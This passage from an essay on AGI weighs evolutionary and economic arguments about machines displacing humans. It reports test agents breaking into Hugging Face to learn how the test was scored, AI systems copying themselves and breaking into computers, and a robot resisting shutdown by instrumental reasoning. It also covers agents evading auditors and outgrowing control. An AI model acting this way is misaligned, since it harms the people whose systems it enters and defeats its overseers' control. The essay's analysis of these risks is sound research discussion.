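per point, which puts the strength of the loop at a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

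They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Smaller gains make the loop weaker. It is weaker still because faster staff speed up only part of the research, since much of the cost is computing power for experiments.

Other corrections make it stronger. One estimate the paper cites is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that number in the formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the latest models probably add more per point. METR (2026), where two of the co-authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

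Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one it cannot. Even if AI made the first half free, the total cost would only halve. An acceleration could also stay narrow. Agents might become very good at making programs run faster, where a computer can check every attempt, without getting better at learning in unfamiliar surroundings. Machines would then redesign themselves faster and faster but still lack the adaptability that sceptics say is missing. But a search for better algorithms might also find one that learns from little experience or updates its weights during use, and the gains would then spread.

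According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, said in October 2025 that the company was at the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI", according to Scientific American. By May 2026, he put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. A model could do that without crossing the threshold if each successor were only slightly better than the last and took longer to build.

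### What experts expect

The most quoted survey result against current methods comes from a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The panel asked AI researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, most of them academics, and 76% of those who answered the question chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This is a judgement about one method, so it doesn't conflict with premise 1. It also predates nearly all the systems in this section, and "current approaches" is vague. Respondents might have been thinking of larger models trained only to predict text, and developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

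AI Impacts, a research project, ran a larger survey in late 2023. It contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded. It asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The survey asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

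An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be almost the same. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that their answers depended much on the wording of the question. In the same survey, roughly half of respondents gave at least a 50% chance to a version of Good's argument, in which technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research.

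The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. Its standing panel began with 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. In April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel for the probability that most of its members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80%. Assuming this happens by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who gave both median expert answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%.

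That standard is much higher than the one Morris and colleagues use, the median skilled adult, which partly explains the gap between these dates and claims that AGI is already here. Forecasters were also cautious about faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates, published by METR in August 2025, of the chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%.

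Such panels have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The contest's problems are short and have checkable answers, so the same forecasters may have been less wrong about kinds of work where AI has improved more slowly.

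## Whether more intelligent machines would displace humans

FRI asked its forecasters when machines would outperform professionals, but not what would happen to the professionals. That depends largely on whether the more intelligent party wins the competition that matters (premise 3).

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, credit intelligence with humans' dominance over other species, and note that people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. But being more intelligent does not guarantee success. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus evolved to manipulate its mammalian hosts even though it has no brain.

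### Could machines be a species?

Suleyman and Kokotajlo both called advanced AI a new species. To compete with us as a species, machines would have to evolve. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin stated that evolution by natural selection requires individuals to vary, offspring to resemble their parents, and some variants to leave more offspring than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions, at least loosely:

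- **Variation.** Models differ in their weights, and users give the same model different instructions and harnesses.
- **Heredity.** A copy of a model has exactly the same weights. Even when developers train a new model from scratch, they usually reuse the design, data and training environments that worked before.
- **Differences in reproduction.** Companies run a popular model on more servers and build new versions from it, while they withdraw an unpopular one.

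The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to web browsers, which vary, inherit features and die out. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022, and its successor, Edge, is built on the same codebase as its rival, Chrome.

AI systems can also evolve in ways that animals cannot. For example, a developer can train the next model on what the last one learned, whereas children are not born speaking the languages their parents learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist who thought that animals inherit traits their parents acquire. It distinguishes this from ordinary selection among existing variants and from evolution in which the agents themselves decide where to search for improvements.

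Boudry and Friederich stress that a population can be more or less Darwinian. Animals mostly inherit from two parents and change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once. This makes lines of descent harder to trace, and natural selection explains less of how AI systems change.

Biologists often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, but they classify bacteria, which do not mate, by descent and genetic similarity. A family of models descended from the same weights could be a species in that second sense. It would still depend on engineers to reproduce, but many cows depend on farmers to reproduce and still belong to a species.

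The evolving unit might also be a person together with a machine. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that natural selection could act on the pair if parents passed on their AI devices' algorithms to their children. Families with helpful algorithms would then compete with other families, and machines would gain no separate evolutionary advantage from displacing people.

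### How one competitor excludes another

In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes with the same food. Each did well alone, but together one drove the other out. The loser could coexist with a third species, which fed in a different part of the tube. Ecologists call the first outcome competitive exclusion and describe it with the Lotka-Volterra equations. For a population of machines $M$ and one of humans $H$, they are

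$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r_M M\left(1 - \frac{M + aH}{K_M}\right), \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\left(1 - \frac{H + bM}{K_H}\right).$$

- $r_M$ and $r_H$ are the rates at which the populations grow when they have plenty of room.
- $K_M$ and $K_H$ are the carrying capacities, the numbers that could live there without the other population.
- $a$ is how much one human takes from the machines, compared with one more machine.
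- $b$ is how much one machine takes from the humans, compared with one more human.

Suppose the carrying capacities are 200 machines and 100 humans, and $a$ is 0.5. If $b$ is 0.8, 200 machines use as much of what humans need as 160 people would. The environment can support only 100 people, so the human population falls to zero. If $b$ is 0.3, 200 machines use as much as 60 people would, so some humans survive and use some of what the machines need. The populations settle at about 176 machines and 47 humans.

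Humans survive in this example only if $b K_M$ is less than $K_H$. The table shows the final number of humans with the original machines and with machines that can support twice as many copies of themselves.

| Effect of a machine on humans, $b$ | Humans left if $K_M = 200$ | Humans left if $K_M = 400$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 67 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 47 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the machines' carrying capacity leaves fewer humans when $b$ is 0.2 or 0.3. It makes no difference when $b$ is 0, because the machines need nothing that humans need, or when $b$ is 0.8, because the machines exclude humans even before the doubling. The outcome therefore depends on the overlap in needs as well as ability. Greater ability could reduce the overlap, for example if machines learned to build their power stations in space.

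In this example, the condition for survival does not depend on the growth rates, so the ease of copying software would make machines displace us sooner but would not change whether they do.

The real value of $b$ is hard to estimate. Computers need electricity, water, metals and land, and a field of solar panels can take the place of a field of wheat. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. That follows if the system keeps growing until it reaches some limit, whereas an ordinary product stops spreading when people stop buying it. So far, machines have also helped people grow food and treat disease, which would make $b$ negative and raise the number of humans above 100.

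The equations also leave out laws, treaties and off switches, which people, unlike paramecia, could use to try to limit the number of machines.

### The gorilla problem

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. He calls this the "gorilla problem", because gorillas, our close relatives, are endangered and their future depends on what people decide.

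People cleared forest that gorillas needed because they wanted farms and timber, not because they wanted to defeat the gorillas, so Russell's analogy does not require hostile machines. It also allows for a better outcome, since the mountain gorilla has recovered under human protection from about 250 animals in the early 1980s to more than 1,000. But the gorillas had no say in this recovery, which supports Russell's point about control.

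One difference is that gorillas did not design us. If they had been able to choose which early humans could breed, they would have preferred ones that left forests alone. Much of the debate about evolution and AI concerns whether people will keep that kind of control over AI systems.

### Would selection make machines selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on *A Definition of AGI*, thinks more intelligent machines may displace humans. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

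In the scenario Hendrycks describes, companies give their AI agents goals and constraints. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and earns higher profits, so competitors copy it. Owners check the agents less and less because checking is slow and costly. Eventually the agents develop their own successors, and new generations might then follow one another within minutes.

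By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also includes AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. This definition is so broad that it might also cover tractors that replace farm workers. The argument is frightening mainly because "selfish" also suggests agents that deceive their owners and resist being switched off, but evidence that an AI is selfish in the broad sense is not evidence that it would do these things.

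Hendrycks supports his use of Darwinism beyond biology with the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of a trait $z$ from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves. The first term is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the change in the trait between an individual and its copies.

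Suppose that half of all AI agents bend the rules and half do not. If each rule-bender leaves three exact copies and each of the others leaves one, three quarters of the next generation will bend the rules. If customers and regulators prefer honest agents, and the numbers of copies are reversed, the share falls to a quarter. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they establish that selection occurs but not which traits it favours.

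### The answer from domestication

Boudry and Friederich give a similar reply. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that Hendrycks draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Dogs also meet the conditions, but breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient.

An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems still meet this criterion because people decide which ones to develop and release. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes even the Darwin Gödel Machine as domesticated. It uses a language model to write new versions of the programming agents in its archive, but humans chose the coding tests, such as SWE-bench, that determine which versions it keeps. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulation that soon produced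 parasites as small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and computing time without a human-set goal.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Armies could breed them to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the systems' traits would reflect what their breeders wanted.

Market competition could still reward bad traits that no breeder intended. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers avoided airlines they thought dangerous, and regulators set minimum standards. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and its costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

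The comparison with aviation is encouraging but limited. A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually find its cause. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI systems are more opaque than aircraft and have far more uses. Passengers also pay for their own safety, whereas a company that buys a rule-bending agent may leave others to suffer the consequences.

### Can breeders keep control?

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how the AI reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They consider even breeder scenarios dangerous because AI developers select for intelligence, which helps a system escape, unlike traits that farmers have bred animals for, such as fur colour.

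Boudry replies that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for greater ability without making them harder to control. I don't find this convincing, because nothing a chess program learns is useful outside chess, whereas a model that writes software and finds security flaws is learning the skills it would need to escape.

Control also has to be very good. Suppose auditors delete 90% of rule-bending agents in each generation, and each one they miss leaves three copies. A rule-bender then leaves 0.3 copies on average, and a population of 1,000 would shrink to fewer than one after six generations. But if one agent happens to be able to hide from the auditors and its copies inherit that ability, it will have 59,049 descendants after ten generations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics.

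Boudry and Friederich answer that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without any designer noticing and selecting against it. Developers, unlike farmers, can also retrain a model that misbehaves. Retraining changes the trait directly and belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

Retraining helps only if someone notices the fault. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argues that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a million customers using it once each would see about ten failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also managed without knowing anything about genes. But a faulty model may be running in thousands of companies at once, so it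 could harm far more people than a dangerous dog could.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

A second reply to Hendrycks concerns motives. In 2019 Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that evolution gave people a drive to dominate, and that an engineered machine has no reason to share it. Boudry thinks the word "goal" causes confusion, because an animal's goals include a permanent drive to stay alive, while a computer's are narrow targets that someone has set. He says a language model will sit there "until the end of time" if nobody asks it anything.

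The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that some sub-goals are useful for almost any goal. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without an evolved fear of death. Boudry considers the argument speculative. It does assume that the robot plans ahead and gives little weight to its owner's wish to switch it off, both of which depend on how developers trained it.

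An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence for both sides. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Nothing in this finding suggests a general drive for power, which fits Boudry's view, but the agents still did serious harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. A commenter on Boudry's essay cited the incident as evidence that an AI can act against people without malice.

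Agents can also run for days without waiting for questions. A user could instruct one to make money and copy itself, in which case the drive to do so would come from the user.

### If machines went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced in the wild and competed for computing power or money would be a grave danger. The disagreement is about how close that is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They concede that this isn't yet evolution, which would also require the copies to vary and compete over many generations.

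Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable criteria for deciding when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. They would assess the whole agentic system, not just the model. This seems sensible because a model that cannot copy itself on its own may be able to do so with a harness that rents servers.

Boudry expects feral AIs to be a lasting nuisance, like computer viruses. Defenders have kept up with viruses for decades, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He mentions one exception, the large animals that our ancestors hunted to extinction. This exception is awkward for his argument because the hunters were far more intelligent than their prey. Boudry answers that feral AIs would have to compete with obedient ones working for us. If he is right, human safety would depend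 on the loyalty and strength of other machines.

*Robot Evolution* argues that feral robots with physical bodies and only an animal's intelligence could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

### What a human hour is worth

Machines can also compete with people for work, and companies are already buying them to do that work. Economists often respond to this concern with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything.

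Suppose the freight insurer has a machine that outperforms its clerk at both parts of her job.

| | Machine, per hour | Clerk, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 100 | 1 |
| Phone calls handled | 20 | 1 |

The clerk takes an hour to handle one call, which frees the machine for three minutes, enough time to settle five claims. She could have settled only one claim in that hour, so the insurer gains by having her answer the phone. Her comparative advantage is in calls, even though the machine handles them 20 times as fast as she does.

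If a machine can do in three minutes what takes a worker an hour, her work still has some value, but an insurer will never pay her more for that hour than the price of three minutes of machine time. If a machine hour costs $10, her hourly wage cannot exceed 50 cents. She could earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 only if a machine hour cost at least $145, and the price of computing tends to fall. People can therefore keep a comparative advantage in some work and still not earn enough to live on.

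Even the 50 cents is correct only if employing her costs nothing else. If the machine takes more than three minutes to explain the call to her and check the result, the insurer loses money by employing her at any wage.

Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about three million in 1960. Horses could pull a plough as well as before, but once farmers had tractors, a horse's work was no longer worth the price of its feed.

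Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the comparison of humans to ants in a world of far more capable machines. An AGI might still trade with us, because it could always use the time it spends on one task for another. But people do not trade with ants, probably because explaining a task to an ant would take longer than doing it.

### The race between automation and investment

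The clerk's wage also depends on how many machines there are and what they can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into small tasks of different complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. They find that wages depend on whether automation advances faster than capital, including the machines themselves, accumulates.

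A much simpler economy than theirs shows why. It has 100 workers and machines that can do the work of 300 more. Each unit of output takes one unit of work, spread evenly across all tasks, and machines can do only the automated tasks. The table shows how much output one extra worker adds, which roughly sets the wage in a competitive market.

| Share of tasks automated | With 300 machines | With 900 machines |
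|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In a hypothetical economy with 100 workers and 300 machines, automation raises wages at first. When machines can do half the tasks, each worker has to supply only half the labor for each unit of output and so can support two units. When machines can do 80% of the tasks, the workers could support 500 units, but workers and machines together can produce only 400. Some workers then have to do tasks that machines can also do, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, and wages collapse even though a fifth of the tasks still need people. With 900 machines, wages would not collapse until a larger share of tasks had been automated.

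Korinek and Suh reach the same conclusions in a more general model. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Scarce resources in fixed supply can make the decline worse, as workers and machines would then compete for them, like the two species of *Paramecium* did.

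In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens after AGI arrives and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which economic growth requires, from supplementary work, which it does not. He argues that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. According to Fortune's summary, his view is that most jobs are not important enough to automate.

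In Restrepo's model, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, much as the clerk's wage could not exceed the price of three minutes of machine time. Workers' share of national income also approaches zero, which can happen without wages falling. If 100 workers earn $50,000 each and machines produce another $5 million, workers receive half the total. If the machines' output grows to $495 million and wages do not change, workers receive 1% but are no poorer.

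Whether people become poorer depends on the price of computing power. If computing power has very valuable uses elsewhere, a company may pay a person well to do work that would otherwise use it. If it becomes cheap relative to food and housing, wages can fall below subsistence. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo's economic definition of AGI and call his predictions striking, but those predictions concern a world where computing is abundant and give little guidance on the years before that.

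### Losing control without a takeover

People with low wages would still have some power if they owned the machines or could vote to tax them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) asks how long they would keep that power. It argues that even incremental progress in AI could end in existential catastrophe, without any machine being hostile.

The argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and protest, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines do the work and most tax revenue comes from the companies that own them, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. Businesses gain less from serving people with little money. Each loss of influence makes the next harder to prevent, because the machines' owners can use their wealth to shape the law.

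Oil-rich countries provide a partial test of how governments treat citizens whose taxes they do not depend on. Some governments funded by oil revenue largely ignore their citizens. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy that shares the money widely. It already had strong institutions when it discovered the oil, which suggests that countries would do better to strengthen theirs before machines do most of the work.

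*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path that ends with people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic needs. Because no single system or event causes this outcome, the paper's remedies focus more on managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs than on making any one model safe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for combining gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. That combination is questionable because, if most people lost their income, they might strike, elect governments that restrict AI, or attack data centres. A backlash could stop the process, but only if it came while people still had enough influence to succeed.

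Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome can be avoided, but only with substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination. Their argument changes premise 3 considerably, because machines could displace humans without competing with them or being more intelligent, provided that institutions come to depend on machines instead of people.

### What has happened to employment

So far there is no sign of general displacement. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations studied. Many of those workers used chatbots, but the models were much less capable than today's and seldom worked as agents.

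In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their 2025 study of American employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with a relative decline of 13% in the first version.

AI may not be the whole cause. Technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, which hurt young programmers in particular. But in the first study, older workers in the same occupations did much better. Its suggested explanation is that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience.

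If that is right, experienced workers are protected by something close to the ability that current models lack, which is to keep learning on the job. The clerk's feel for a suspicious invoice would protect her job more than anything she learned from the manual. Progress in continual learning could then affect employment far more than higher exam scores would.

The average may also hide an early stage of displacement. An employer who no longer needs junior staff can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. This affects people looking for their first job years before it reduces the number of experienced workers.

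### Is general intelligence necessary?

To take over a particular job, a machine only has to do that job cheaply and well enough. Tractors displaced horses from farm work, though they could do nothing else that a horse does. Switches with no intelligence replaced hundreds of thousands of telephone operators.

A machine can reduce employment even if it cannot do a whole job. Suppose an insurer has five clerks processing claims, and a machine can do 80% of each clerk's work. One clerk could then do what is left, and the other four would lose their jobs unless the insurer had five times as many claims. Demand does sometimes grow. After American banks installed cash machines, each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, so the total number of tellers did not fall for many years.

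The remaining 20% may also be hard to separate from the rest. A client may have no use for work that is only mostly right, as with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

General intelligence matters more for what happens to workers after a machine displaces them. Telephone operators replaced by automatic switches could become typists, because a switch cannot learn to type. A machine as adaptable as a person could also learn their next job, perhaps before they did. Narrow machines can therefore displace people from many occupations, but only machines with something close to general intelligence could leave them with no better occupation to move to.

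Developers may be able to make up for models' lack of adaptability by training them for new occupations. If training a model for a new occupation that employs 50,000 people took six months and cost $10 million, that would be $200 per job, and every copy of the model could then do the work. A displaced worker who needed three years to retrain would find the new occupation automated before she qualified, even if the model needed thousands of times as many examples as a person and never learned from its own mistakes.
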